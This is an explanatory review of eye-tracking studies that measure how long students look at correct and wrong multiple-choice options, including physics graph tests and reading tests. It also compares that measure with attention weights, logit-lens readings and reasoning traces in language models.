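# Time spent on correct and wrong answer options as evidence of sound reasoning in people and language models

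## Background: concept tests, eye tracking and how a language model picks an option

A multiple-choice score reflects which options a test taker chose but not how they chose them, so a test taker can get a question right without understanding it. A blind guess among five options is right one time in five, and ruling out two obviously wrong options first raises the chance to one in three. A half-understood formula also sometimes gives the right number. The same problem arises with language models, the AI systems that generate text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers test them on large multiple-choice benchmarks, and a model that always answers A gets a quarter of the questions right on a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly across the letters.

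Teachers and evaluators can therefore use evidence about how a test taker reached an answer, as well as the answer itself. For people, one source of this evidence is an eye tracker, which can record how long they look at each option. A language model has no gaze, so similar evidence has to come from its internal calculations or the text it writes.

### Concept tests and their wrong options

A concept test is a multiple-choice test whose wrong options, called distractors, come from known misunderstandings of a subject. A well-documented example is the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics, which covers graphs of position, velocity and acceleration against time (kinematics is the description of motion). According to *Testing student interpretation of kinematics graphs* (Beichner, 1994), some of its distractors target graph-reading difficulties that earlier researchers had reported. For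 others, Beichner asked a group of students open-ended questions and turned their most frequent mistakes into options. Beichner gave draft versions to 134 community college students who had already studied the topic. Fifteen science educators then took the revised test, criticised the items and matched each one to the skill it should measure.

For example, Barniol, Zavala and Dominguez (2024), in *The effect of calculus and kinematics contexts on students’ understanding of graphs*, gave students an item from a shortened version of the test. It showed a velocity-time graph on which a straight line climbs from 0 to 5 metres per second over 4 seconds. The students had to find how far the object's position changes in that time. The answer is the area under the line, which is a triangle because the line starts at zero.

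| Option | How a student can arrive at it |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 4 × 5, the area of a rectangle |
| 10 m (correct) | ½ × 4 × 5, the area of the triangle |
| 5.0 m | The height of the line at 4 seconds, straight off the vertical axis |
| 1.25 m | 5 ÷ 4, the slope of the line, which is the acceleration |
| 0.8 m | 4 ÷ 5, the same division upside down |

Barniol and colleagues suggest that students who choose 20 m are using the formula *d = vt* (distance equals velocity times time), which works only when velocity is constant. Here the object starts from rest and averages 2.5 metres per second, so it travels only half of the 20 m. Klein, Lichtenberger and colleagues (2019) describe the same error, calculating the area of a rectangle instead of a triangle, for one item in *Visual attention while solving the test of understanding graphs in kinematics*, an eye-tracking study that used a 26-item version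 of the test.

A strong distractor is a wrong option that many of the people who answer incorrectly choose. In a good concept test, it matches a mistake that students really make. Other wrong options mostly fill out the list, and almost nobody chooses them.

A wrong answer to such an item is informative, since 20 m points to one mistake and 1.25 m to another. A correct answer can be harder to interpret. Students did well on an item Beichner examined, whose graph was flat at a steady 3 metres per second. Beichner compared their answers with those to a harder area item and concluded that they had simply multiplied velocity by time, "not even realizing they were finding an area". That method works on a flat graph, but it gives the wrong answer of 20 m on the sloping one.

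### Recording where people look

*Small number enumeration processes of deaf or hard-of-hearing students*, an eye-tracking study in mathematics education, explains that sharp vision covers only a patch about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. To take in detail, a reader therefore has to keep moving their eyes. Each pause on one spot is a fixation, and each fast jump to the next is a saccade. *Eye tracking in physics education research* (Hahn and Klein, 2022), a review of 33 journal articles, gives 100 to 600 milliseconds as the typical range for the average fixation. An eye tracker estimates where the person is looking many times a second, and software sorts these readings into fixations and saccades, usually by how fast the eye is moving.

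To relate gaze coordinates to what is on the screen, researchers mark areas of interest, which are regions within which they count gaze. On a multiple-choice item, these might be one box around the question and a smaller box around each option. Dwell time is the total time the gaze stays within such a region. Some studies call it visit duration or viewing time, and Hahn and Klein define it as the total duration of all fixations and saccades there.

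Suppose a student reading option B makes three fixations, of 200, 250 and 300 milliseconds, with two saccades of 30 milliseconds between them. The dwell time on B is the sum of these, 810 milliseconds. Two other common measures from the same recording are the fixation count, which is 3, and the mean fixation duration, which is 250 milliseconds. If the student looks at the other options and then returns to B for another 400 milliseconds, the dwell time on B rises to 1,210 milliseconds. This total doesn't show whether the student took one long look at B or came back for a second one.

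Inferring what people are thinking from these eye measurements requires an assumption. The usual one is the eye-mind assumption, which the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed in work on reading. It holds that people attend to what they are looking at, and that the length of a gaze indicates how long the reader needs to process the word. Of the 33 articles that Hahn and Klein reviewed, only 14 gave an explicit theoretical basis for interpreting gaze, and 13 of those appealed to the eye-mind assumption.

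The assumption is a reasonable rough guide, but it can fail. People can attend to something at the edge of vision without turning their eyes to it, which psychologists call covert attention. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (2025) also cautions that longer fixations need not mean more mental effort, since an observer may keep looking at a picture of flowers because they are pleasant. Similarly, someone who looks at "10 m" for a long time may be checking it carefully or thinking about something else.

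### How a transformer answers a four-option question

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied how transformers handle multiple-choice questions. In one simple example, the prompt contains the statement that corn is yellow, a question about the colour of corn, and the options A (yellow), B (grey), C (blue) and D (pink). It ends with "The correct answer is:", and the model has to supply the next piece of text.

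Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers that represents what it has computed so far at that position. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the study, has 32 layers.

Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. To update the token at position *t*, a head computes an attention weight for that token and for every token before it. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The head then forms a weighted sum:

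output at *t* = Σ *a*(*t*, *j*) × *v*(*j*), over all positions *j* up to and including *t*

Here *a*(*t*, *j*) is the attention weight on position *j*, and *v*(*j*) is the information that the head extracts from that position. After one more transformation, the result is added to the running representation at *t*. If the weights on the "yellow" line of the corn prompt add up to 0.7, most of what the head copies forward comes from that line. The other kind of component, the multi-layer perceptron, processes each position separately and cannot move information between positions.

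Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so every position in the prompt has 1,024 sets of attention weights. Researchers who want a single number for the model's attention to option A therefore have to choose which heads to include and how to combine them.

Information in these models flows only forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones. The position of option A comes before the other three options and can carry no information about them. The last position, after "The correct answer is:", has the whole question behind it, and the answer comes from there. When the running representation at that position leaves the final layer, the model converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

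*p*(A) = exp(*s*(A)) / Σ exp(*s*(*w*)), over every token *w* in the vocabulary

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A letter whose score is 2 points above another's is about 7.4 times as probable. Wiegreffe and colleagues take the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer.

To give the correct letter, the model has to identify yellow as the answer and connect yellow with the letter A, a step that researchers call symbol binding. A model may identify the right colour but give the wrong letter, much as a student may work out 10 m but tick the wrong box.

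### What written reasoning adds

In the corn example, the model produces its letter after a single pass through its layers. Many models can also write out their working before they answer, and this text is called a reasoning trace. The model writes the trace one token at a time, adding each token to the input and running through its layers again to choose the next one. If it has written that the area under the line is a triangle, attention heads at later positions can use that statement. This lets the model spread a calculation that is too long for one pass over hundreds of passes.

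An evaluator can also read the trace. On the kinematics item, it might show the model calculating 4 × 5, then writing that the velocity was not constant and starting again. The written steps may not have produced the answer, though, because a model can write a plausible argument for a letter that it would have chosen without one.

That leaves three quantities that could stand in for a person's dwell time on an option:

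- The attention weight on an option's tokens measures how heavily a head draws on that option when it updates a later position.
- The preference between options at each layer can be read with the logit lens, a method that turns the running representation in a middle layer into provisional next-token probabilities.
- The written reasoning spent on each option is the number of words or sentences in the trace that deal with it.

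### Correct, confident and sound

An answer is correct if it matches the answer key. Confidence is how strongly the test taker believes the chosen option is correct. Klein and colleagues had students rate their confidence in each response from 1 to 6. For a model, the nearest equivalent is the probability it assigns to the letter it picks. Sound reasoning means reaching an answer through considerations that support it, rather than through a guess, a cue or a shortcut that happens to give the right option.

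A student's reasoning, confidence and score do not always match. On the sloping graph, one student can calculate the triangle's area properly and still doubt the result, while another can wrongly answer 20 m with complete certainty. A third can calculate 10 m correctly but mark the wrong box, and so score zero despite sound reasoning. A student can also reach 10 m by another sound method, which is to find the acceleration, 1.25 metres per second squared, and then compute ½ × 1.25 × 4². Because "1.25 m" is one of the wrong options, that student's glance at it need not be a sign of confusion.

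The flat graph is a harder case. Multiplying velocity by time works when velocity is constant, so a student who multiplied because they noticed the line was flat reasoned soundly. A student who would multiply on any graph did not, but would write down the same working, choose the same option and might feel equally sure of it. The two students would give different answers only if the line sloped.

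Language models can also give the same answer for different reasons. In the corn example, one model may answer A because A is the letter next to "yellow", and another because it is biased towards A. Moving the correct colour to a different letter distinguishes the two models, and Wiegreffe and colleagues put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn before choosing which models to study. Whether reasoning was sound therefore depends partly on what the test taker would have done with a slightly different question, which a recording of one answer to one item may not show.

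## How dwell time on answer options is measured, and what the main study found

The main evidence that time spent looking at the options differs between right and wrong answers comes from the kinematics-graph test. Klein and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 115 school students, 68 in Germany and 47 in Switzerland, as they worked through all 26 items after finishing the topic in class. The students sat in their school libraries, up to four at a time, each at a screen with its own eye tracker. They had no time limit but could not return to earlier items. When they were ready, they pressed a button, gave their answer and rated their confidence. This produced 2,990 responses, 1,773 correct and 1,217 incorrect.

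### From gaze to seconds per option

Each item filled one screen, with the question at the top and five options. Klein and colleagues drew a rectangle around each option, with no overlap. They made the five rectangles the same size because a bigger one would catch more stray gaze, adding to the time recorded for its option. Sizes could vary between items because the study compared options only within the same item.

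The tracker was accurate to about 0.4 degrees. In *Test of understanding graphs in kinematics*, a follow-up paper on the same students, Klein, Becker and colleagues (2021) give their average distance from the screen as 62 centimetres. At that distance, 0.4 degrees is about 4 millimetres on the screen. If two short numbers such as "10 m" and "20 m" are close together, an error of that size can cause a glance at one to be recorded as a glance at the other.

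The recordings gave five dwell times per student per item, one for the correct option and four for the wrong ones. Klein and colleagues divided the total for the wrong options by four to make it comparable with the time on the correct one. Otherwise, a student who spent 2 seconds on every option would have 2 seconds for the correct option and 8 for the wrong ones, and would seem to favour the wrong ones.

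Subtracting this average from the time on the correct option gives the correct-option difference:

correct-option difference = *T*(correct) − [*T*(wrong 1) + *T*(wrong 2) + *T*(wrong 3) + *T*(wrong 4)] ÷ 4

Here *T* is the dwell time in seconds. Suppose that on the item about the area under a sloping line, a student spends 6 seconds on the correct answer, 10 m, 4 seconds on 20 m, and 1, 2 and 1 seconds on the other three options. The wrong options average 8 ÷ 4 = 2 seconds, so the difference, which can only be calculated with the answer key, is 6 − 2 = +4 seconds.

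For a finer comparison, Klein and colleagues also sorted the wrong options by how often students chose them. They labeled the wrong option chosen most often on each item "most popular", any others chosen by more than 10% of students "popular", and the rest "unpopular".

Finally, Klein and colleagues used an analysis of variance to test whether the gap in dwell time between the correct option and the wrong ones depended on whether the student had answered correctly. This kind of dependence is called an interaction. With two kinds of option and two kinds of response, testing it amounts to calculating the correct-option difference for every response and comparing the average for correct responses with the average for incorrect ones. The result is an *F* value, the ratio of the differences between groups to the scatter within them, and chance alone would rarely produce a large one.

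### Total time on the options followed confidence

Before separating the options, Klein and colleagues compared the total time students spent on all five, which barely differed between correct and incorrect responses (*F* = 7.59). The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation and missed the study's strict significance threshold (*p* < 0.001). It would have met the usual threshold of 0.05, but with almost 3,000 responses even a trivial difference can do that. Time spent on the question itself did not differ significantly either (*F* = 0.21).

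Confidence made more of a difference. Students spent longer on the options when they were less sure of their answer, whether or not it was right (*F* = 118.2, Cohen's *d* = 0.34). Cohen's *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations, and 0.34 counts as small. Students also spent longer on the question when they were less sure, but this difference was smaller (*d* = 0.20). The whole test took about 20 minutes on average. Students who took longer were slightly less confident (a correlation of −0.25), but the correlation between total time and score was too weak to distinguish from zero.

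Klein and colleagues suggest that a confident student already knows which number or graph feature to look for, while an unsure one has to compare several options. In their follow-up paper, they counted how often the gaze jumped from one option to another, and the results fit this account. On items that describe a motion in words and offer graphs as options, there were 18.3 jumps per low-confidence response and 14.8 per high-confidence response. Incorrect and correct responses hardly differed, at 17.7 and 17.3.

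Long total dwell time is therefore a sign of doubt more than of error. Students rated their confidence at 78% of the scale on average when they were right and 63% when they were wrong. But on one of the items about the area under a line, average confidence was 70% even though only 38% of students answered correctly. Another 36% chose the option that matches the area of a rectangle, and many of them presumably saw no reason to hesitate.

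### Splitting the time between correct and wrong options

When Klein and colleagues separated the correct option from the wrong ones, dwell times differed between correct and incorrect responses. The interaction between response correctness and option type was large (*F* = 540, reported *d* = 0.95). On all 26 items, students who answered correctly spent longer on the correct option than students who answered incorrectly. They also spent less time on the average wrong option on every item except item 12.

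The correct-option difference shows how much this varied. The table works it out for five items from the average times in the study.

| Item | Students who answered correctly | Students who answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 8.27 − 2.63 = 5.64 s | 3.02 − 3.06 = −0.04 s |
| 1 | 5.76 − 3.55 = 2.21 s | 3.39 − 4.63 = −1.24 s |
| 15 | 10.2 − 3.46 = 6.74 s | 7.56 − 5.38 = 2.18 s |
| 20 | 4.72 − 3.02 = 1.70 s | 3.75 − 3.74 = 0.01 s |
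| 12 | 4.31 − 4.22 = 0.09 s | 4.23 − 3.21 = 1.02 s |

The effect was clearest on item 21, where students had to match one graph to another. Students who answered correctly looked at the correct graph more than three times as long as at the average wrong one, while those who answered incorrectly looked at it for about as long as any other. On item 1, students who answered incorrectly looked longer at the average wrong option than at the correct one.

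Item 12 shows the opposite pattern, probably because of its format. It shows five graphs and asks which of them fit a description, and the options are combinations such as "graphs I and III". A wrong combination can include a right graph, so a student may study the right graph and still choose wrongly. Klein and colleagues attribute the missing effect on item 12 and the weak ones on items 20 and 26 to this format, and they recommend analysing such items separately. Item 22 also uses combinations but still showed a clear interaction (*F* = 23.4), so the format seems to make the measure less reliable without always hiding the effect.

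None of this shows why the times differ. The same interaction would appear if students looked longer at whichever option they preferred, a tendency psychologists call gaze bias.

### Zero is not a safe threshold

A positive correct-option difference does not necessarily mean that a student was on the right track. On 9 of the 26 items, even the students who answered incorrectly spent longer on the correct option than on the average wrong one. Their margin was only 0.01 seconds on item 20, but on item 15 it was 2.18 seconds, which is larger than the average margin among students who answered correctly on 14 of the other items.

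Averaging over the wrong options can produce this result by itself. A student might spend 4 seconds on a strong distractor, 3 seconds on the correct option and 1 second on each of the other three, then choose the distractor. The three options the student hardly considered pull the average for wrong options down to 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 seconds, so the correct-option difference is +1.25 seconds, even though the student looked longest at the distractor.

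Options also differ in how long they take to read. If the correct option is the most intricate graph, even students who don't understand it will look at it longer, which raises everyone's difference. Comparing correct and incorrect responders on the same item removes this effect because both groups saw the same graphs, whereas comparing either group's difference with zero does not.

Each item therefore needs its own cut-off. A cut-off halfway between the two groups' averages would be 2.80 seconds on item 21 and about half a second on item 1. To set a cut-off for an item, a researcher first needs recordings from people whose answers to it can be marked.

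Expressing the time as a share makes items easier to compare. Correct responders had a difference of 1.10 seconds on item 4, where the options are numbers, and 5.72 seconds on item 10, where they are written descriptions. Based on the average times, the correct option received about 37% of the total time spent on the options in item 4 and 41% in item 10, so most of the gap in seconds between the two items came from the amount of reading. Using shares doesn't solve the threshold problem, because with five options a difference of zero equals a share of 20%, and incorrect responders on item 15 were above that, at about 26%.

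### Did strong distractors hold the gaze?

Klein and colleagues write in their abstract that incorrect responses went with longer looks at "strong distractors". Their analysis by correctness averages all four wrong options, including ones that almost nobody chose, so it can't show whether an incorrect responder's extra time went to the strong distractor or was spread over all four.

Klein and colleagues analysed distractor strength in relation to total test scores. They divided the students into five bands by score and compared the time each band spent on the four classes of option. Overall, students spent the most time on correct options and the least on unpopular ones. They spent slightly longer on the most popular wrong options than on other popular wrong options (*d* = 0.16). The pattern also changed with score (*F* = 8.1, *d* = 0.27), mainly among the best students, who spent more time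 on correct options and less on all the others.

Even these students looked longer at the most popular wrong options than at the other wrong ones. Klein and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the misconception was still competing with the right idea. The same interpretation appears in an earlier eye-tracking study of the Force Concept Inventory, another physics test. Alternatively, a plausible wrong answer may just take longer to rule out.

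Another problem is that Klein and colleagues took the distractor classes from a 2017 study by Zavala, Tejeda and colleagues, *Modifying the test of understanding graphs in kinematics*, which tested 471 students on an introductory university physics course. The school students did not always choose the same wrong answers. On item 1, option D is classed as the most popular wrong answer, but only 13% of the school students chose it, while 40% chose option E and 34% chose the correct option. The labels for items 7, 15 and 23 also fail to match the school students' most common wrong answer. Mislabelling of this kind would tend to shrink the differences between classes, so the small effect for distractor strength may be an underestimate. Classifying distractors by the choices of the students in the study, or of a separate group from the same schools, would fix this.

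### How much weight the statistics can bear

The test that produced the *F* value of 540 treats almost 3,000 responses as independent, but they came from 115 people who each answered 26 items. A slow reader contributes 26 long dwell times, and an item with complicated graphs contributes 115. Responses that share a student or an item are similar, and a test that ignores this overstates the certainty of its result.

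The separate analyses of each item partly guard against dependence between responses, because each student appears only once in each analysis. The interaction reached the 5% level on 25 of the 26 items. Running 26 tests makes a false positive more likely, so Klein and colleagues also applied a stricter threshold of about 0.2%, which 22 items still met. It is hard to see how dependence between responses could produce that result. Item 13, one of the four that missed the stricter threshold, was also one of the two easiest. Only about 13 students got it wrong, so there was little data for the comparison.

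Some of the reported effect sizes look too high. For two groups of similar size, *d* is roughly 2 × √(*F* ÷ *df*), where *df*, the degrees of freedom, is the number of students minus two. Item 21 has an *F* of 115.1 and 113 degrees of freedom, which gives a *d* of about 2.0. The study reports 5.94, which is too unreliable to cite as an effect size. For item 19, the formula gives about 1.75 and the study reports 3.65. The discrepancy is smaller for weaker effects. For the whole test, the formula gives 0.86 instead of the reported 0.95, which is still a large effect by the usual standards.

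Even with a *d* of 0.86, the measure can describe groups of students well and still be a poor guide to what one student did on one item. If the correct-option differences of correct and incorrect responses formed two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between them would sort about 67% of responses into the right group. Labelling every response "correct" would be right 59% of the time, because 59% of responses were correct. On item 21 the cut-off would do much better, sorting about 84% of responses correctly, compared with 64% if every response were given the same label.

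A mixed-effects model deals with the shared students and items directly. For student *i* on item *j*, a simple version is:

*D*(*i*, *j*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × correct(*i*, *j*) + student(*i*) + item(*j*) + error(*i*, *j*)

*D* is the correct-option difference, and correct(*i*, *j*) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The student term accounts for each person's tendency towards large or small differences, and the item term does the same for each item's graphs and wording. *b*₁ is then the average gap in *D*, in seconds, between correct and incorrect responses. It is worth adding each student's total score as another predictor, because stronger students give more of the correct responses, and *b*₁ may otherwise partly reflect how stronger students read rather than what happens when someone gets an item right.

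### A reading test and a set of course quizzes

*Exploring the validity evidence of a high-stake, second language reading test* (Lim, 2020) reports results for individual distractors. Lim recorded 47 Chinese students at an American university as they answered 14 questions on a practice passage from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, and analyzed the eight questions that best separated stronger from weaker readers. For each question, Lim compared students who answered correctly with those who answered incorrectly, mostly using a statistical test based on the rank order of dwell times. Ranks are a sensible choice because dwell times cannot fall below zero and usually include a few very long ones.

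| Question | Area | Answered correctly | Answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct option | 4.31 s | 2.34 s |
| 1 | One distractor | 3.76 s | 6.62 s |
| 9 | Correct option | 6.40 s | 4.25 s |
| 9 | One distractor | 2.42 s | 4.46 s |
| 8 | Correct option | 4.56 s | 2.70 s |
| 8 | One distractor | 2.57 s | 1.68 s |

On questions 1 and 9, incorrect responders spent more time on a particular distractor, which is the pattern Klein and colleagues describe in their abstract. On question 8, Lim found that correct responders spent longer on both the correct option and a distractor. Incorrect responders also looked at the correct option about a second longer than at that distractor, another case of a positive gap with a wrong answer.

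Some of the groups were very small. On question 10, Lim found that incorrect responders spent 1.28 seconds on one distractor and correct responders spent 0.70, but only nine people had answered incorrectly. Lim also compared several gaze measures on several parts of the screen and reported mainly the results that seemed worth discussing, so a few of them could easily be due to chance. The full correct-option difference can't be calculated without times for all the options. The reading test therefore supports the general pattern but provides little evidence of its size.

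Wang, Xie and Liu (2025), in *Fixations, regressions, and results*, used a mixed-effects model, which the kinematics study lacked. Their data came from weekly quizzes in a course on organisational behaviour, with 34 students, 55 items and 320 attempts. They capped extreme dwell times and measured each one against the same student's usual time, so that slow readers would not distort the results. The model predicted whether an answer was correct, with separate terms for students and items and an adjustment for word count.

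An increase of one standard deviation in dwell time multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.30. About a third of the answers were right, so this increase would raise the chance of a correct answer from 33% to 39%. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.98 to 1.72, so the data are also compatible with no effect (*p* = 0.068). Wang and colleagues call the association educationally meaningful, which seems too strong for a result this uncertain.

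Wang and colleagues also measured time differently from the kinematics study. They added together the time on the question and on all the options, so a long look at the correct answer counted the same as a long look at a distractor. Their result therefore cannot confirm or contradict the interaction. It is best compared with the finding that total time hardly separates right from wrong answers, which it fits reasonably well.

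When Wang and colleagues adjusted for length, they also found, oddly, that students spent less time on items with more words. When they counted only the words in the question, longer questions took more time, as one would expect.

The order in which people look at a question and its options may provide information that total time does not. In *Assessing the validity of test scores using response process data*, Yaneva, Clauser and colleagues (2022) recorded 26 medical students answering clinical questions. They used a machine-learning model to predict correct and incorrect answers from 119 features, most of them measures of gaze. Correct answers were associated with reading the case carefully before turning to the options, and incorrect answers with working backwards from the options to the case. Two students could differ in this way yet spend the same time on every option.

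## Whether looking time shows reasoning or only the choice

When a student answers correctly, the correct option is also the chosen one. Gaze bias could therefore produce the pattern Klein and colleagues found even if looking time were unrelated to reasoning.

### Three students and two measures

In the earlier item about the area under a sloping line, 10 m is correct and 20 m is the strong distractor. Suppose three students each spend 5 seconds on the option they choose and 1 second on each of the other four. The sound solver works out the area of the triangle. The lucky guesser doesn't know how to find the answer and picks 10 m because it is a round number. The misconception holder multiplies 4 by 5 and is certain that the answer is 20 m.

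| Student | Time on 10 m | Time on 20 m | Time on each other option | Correct-option difference | Chosen-option difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solver | 5 s | 1 s | 1 s | +4 s | +4 s |
| Lucky guesser | 5 s | 1 s | 1 s | +4 s | +4 s |
| Misconception holder | 1 s | 5 s | 1 s | −1 s | +4 s |

The correct-option difference distinguishes the misconception holder, who got the question wrong, from the other two students. Those two have the same difference, although only one of them understood the graph.

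The value of −1 also follows from gaze bias alone. If someone spends *g* seconds on the chosen option and *h* seconds on each of the other four, the correct-option difference is:

- *g* − *h* on a correct answer
- *h* − (*g* + 3*h*) ÷ 4 = −(*g* − *h*) ÷ 4 on a wrong answer

Gaze bias alone thus predicts a positive difference on correct answers and a smaller, negative one on wrong answers. It can't explain why even students who answered wrongly had a positive difference on some items.

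Calculating the correct-option difference also requires the answer key, and anyone who has the key can already see whether the answer is right. The measure is useful to them only if it adds information about how the student reached the answer.

The chosen-option difference needs no key:

chosen-option difference = *T*(chosen) − mean *T* of the options not chosen

A stricter version subtracts the time on the rival, the unchosen option that the student looked at longest. If a student spends 4 seconds on the chosen option, 3 on the rival and 1 on each of the other three, the difference is +2.5 seconds against the mean but only +1 second against the rival, which better reflects how close the rival came to the chosen option. But in the table, the chosen-option difference is +4 seconds for all three students under either version. It measures how much longer they looked at the option they chose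 than at the others, whatever their reason for choosing it.

A measure of sound reasoning has to distinguish correct answers reached through sound reasoning from other correct answers. Comparing correct answers with wrong ones can't show whether a measure does this, however large the gap, because a measure that detected only which option was chosen would show the same gap.

### Preference and looking time on a knowledge test

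Lindner, Eitel and colleagues (2014) tested for gaze bias in *Tracking the Decision Making Process in Multiple-Choice Assessment* by asking students which options they had found plausible. They recorded the gaze of 26 students at the University of Kiel answering 21 questions about the brain. Fourteen were master's students in psychology, who knew the subject, and twelve studied economics or law. Each question had four short written options, and the correct options were about as long as the wrong ones, so neither should have taken longer to read.

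After the test, the students went through the questions again on paper. They marked the option they had chosen and any others they had been unable to rule out. The table gives the average time they had spent on each kind of option.

| Kind of option | Psychology students | Economics and law students |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | 0.98 s | 1.38 s |
| Not ruled out, but not chosen | 1.75 s | 1.99 s |
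| Chosen | 2.18 s | 3.07 s |

Both the psychology students and the economics and law students looked longer at options they preferred more. The gap in seconds between the chosen option and the others was larger among the economics and law students, mainly because they were slower overall. The average times imply that, of the time spent on the options, the chosen one received about 37% among the psychology students and 38% among the economics and law students. Yet the psychology students answered 15.2 questions correctly on average and the others only 9.5, so this share did not indicate how much a group knew.

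One result does seem to favour knowledge. Lindner and colleagues found that the psychology students spent 36% of their option time on the correct option, against 29% in the other group. But the psychology students also chose the correct option more often, on 72% of the questions. If a chosen option receives 37% of the time and each of the other three 21%, correct options should receive:

0.72 × 37% + 0.28 × 21% ≈ 33%

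The economics and law students chose correctly 45% of the time, for which the same calculation gives 29%, matching what Lindner and colleagues observed. Gaze bias can therefore account for about 4 of the 7 percentage points between the groups. This estimate is rough because it combines averages over students and questions. Similar reasoning applies to the correlation of 0.85 among the psychology students between test score and the share of time on correct options, since students who choose the correct option more often will also tend to look at it more.

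Wrong answers are more informative here, because the student looked at the correct option and rejected it. When they answered wrongly, the psychology students spent 23% of their time on the correct option and the other students spent 19%, compared with about 21% expected for an average rejected option. Lindner and colleagues attribute the difference to partial knowledge. That is plausible, but the psychology students made only about 80 errors in total, probably on harder questions than many of those the other group missed.

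Lindner and colleagues also divided each student's time on each question into ten equal slices. Students looked more at the option they chose than at the others for most of that time, and the gap widened sharply in the last three slices. In these late looks, students may only be checking a decision they have already made, which would add to the dwell time without contributing to the reasoning. Leaving out the end of each recording would reduce this effect but not remove the bias toward the chosen option, which starts earlier.

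### When people look longer at options they reject

Tsai, Hou and colleagues (2012) had already seen a similar bias in *Visual attention for solving multiple-choice science problem*. Six university students judged the risk of landslides from four images and generally looked longer at the images they chose than at the ones they rejected. With only six people and one problem, the study does little more than illustrate the bias.

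When researchers later checked the finding with over a hundred people, from secondary school students to academics in physics and mathematics, the general trend held but had many exceptions. Some exceptions were experts who were motivated and critical enough to examine the alternatives closely. Others were people who had little motivation, knew too little or were not convinced by their own answer. Some participants eliminated wrong options, while others picked out the right one, with or without checking it. A small chosen-option difference is therefore a poor warning sign, since careful experts can produce one as well as unconvinced guessers.

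*Benefits of using the eye-tracking method for qualitative observation* (Kekule, Spanova and Viiri, 2019) describes two secondary school students, Jane and Eve, whose answers to four mechanics questions were identical and all wrong. One question asked what happens to a rocket's speed while its engine pushes it with a constant force. The speed keeps increasing, but both students chose "constant". Eve took 56 seconds and looked at "constant" longer than at any other option. Jane took 109 seconds, kept going back to the question, and spent very little time on the option she chose. "Constant" was also the shortest option to read, which may partly explain why Jane spent so little time on it.

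Another question was about the rocket's speed after the engine stops. The correct answer was "constant", but both students chose "continuously decreasing". Eve again looked longest at "constant", so her correct-option difference was positive, and an evaluator might mistake this for partial understanding. Kekule and colleagues suggest that her answer to the earlier question had misled her and that she dropped the idea once she noticed this question was different.

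They also noticed that when Eve looked for a long time at two other options in the earlier question, she was looking mainly at the word "constant", which appeared in both. Dwell times for whole options would have suggested that she was weighing up three answers, when she was actually focusing on a single word.

### What gaze can add to the answer

Jane and Eve gave identical answers but read the questions differently, so a recording of how someone reads can contain information that their answer does not. It is harder to show this for a larger group while ruling out differences that only reflect which answer each person chose.

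Han, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Eye-tracking of visual attention in web-based assessment using the Force Concept Inventory*, recorded 89 university students taking a 30-question test on force and motion. One group took it before seven weeks of teaching and another afterwards. The students tested beforehand looked mostly at the naive options, which match common misconceptions, and ignored the expert ones. Those tested afterwards looked mainly at the expert options but still paid a lot of attention to the naive ones. Han and colleagues conclude that naive and expert thinking were competing. But some students presumably still chose naive options after the teaching, and gaze bias would make them look at those options. The case for competition would be stronger if the attention to naive options persisted when students answered correctly.

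Madsen, Larson and colleagues (2012), in *Differences in visual attention*, measured gaze on the diagram instead of the answer options. They gave six physics problems to 11 doctoral or postdoctoral physicists and 13 psychology students. In earlier interviews, the researchers had identified the part of each diagram that people relied on when they answered wrongly. One problem shows the positions of two balls at one-second intervals and asks when their speeds match. The relevant part is the distance each ball covers between 2 and 3 seconds, and the misleading part is at 1 second, when the balls are side by side.

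On this problem, people who answered correctly spent 50% of their diagram time on the relevant part, compared with 26% for those who answered incorrectly. Correct solvers gave significantly more attention to the relevant parts on five of the six problems, and incorrect solvers gave significantly more to the misleading parts, also on five of the six. None of these differences appeared in the first two seconds that people spent looking away from the question text.

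Measuring looking time on the diagram does not always remove the confound. The common wrong answer to the ball problem is "1 second", so someone who prefers that answer has a reason to keep looking at the 1-second position. A problem that asks for a ranking of three ski slopes gives more convincing evidence. To solve it, people need to notice that all three slopes are the same height. Correct solvers spent 29% of their diagram time on the relevant part and 41% on the slopes themselves, compared with 15% and 62% for incorrect solvers. No single answer refers to the height, so a preference for one answer is less able to explain this difference. The result suggests that gaze can reflect which information people use. However, most of the correct solvers were probably physicists, so the difference may also reflect how physicists usually read diagrams.

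Speirs and Sandlin (2025), in *Using Eye-tracking to Study Intuitive Reasoning on a Kinematics Graph Tasks*, measured students' knowledge separately from their answers. They gave 63 physics students two screening questions about finding speed from a position-time graph, then showed them a graph with two lines and asked when the two objects had the same speed. The correct answer is the time when the lines have the same slope, but many people choose the time when the lines cross.

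Eleven students passed both screening questions and still chose the crossing point. They looked at it for longer than students who failed the screening and made the same choice. Speirs and Sandlin interpret this as a conflict between an intuitive answer and what the students knew about slopes. Because both groups chose the same answer, the choice cannot explain the extra time. Part of it may just reflect slower work, since students who passed the screening also took longer over the whole question.

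Students who answered all three questions correctly divided their time almost equally between the crossing point and the place where the slopes match. All of them looked at the crossing point first. If they had to reject an intuitive answer before finding the right one, the time they spent on the wrong feature was part of sound reasoning, and a measure that counted it against them would penalise checking.

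### Sound and lucky correct answers

None of these studies shows that dwell time separates correct answers reached by sound reasoning from lucky ones. Speirs and Sandlin came close to a design that could test this, since their screening questions identified students who probably could not have reasoned their way to the answer. However, 14 of the 15 students who answered the final question correctly had passed both screening questions, which left one possible lucky answer, too few for a comparison.

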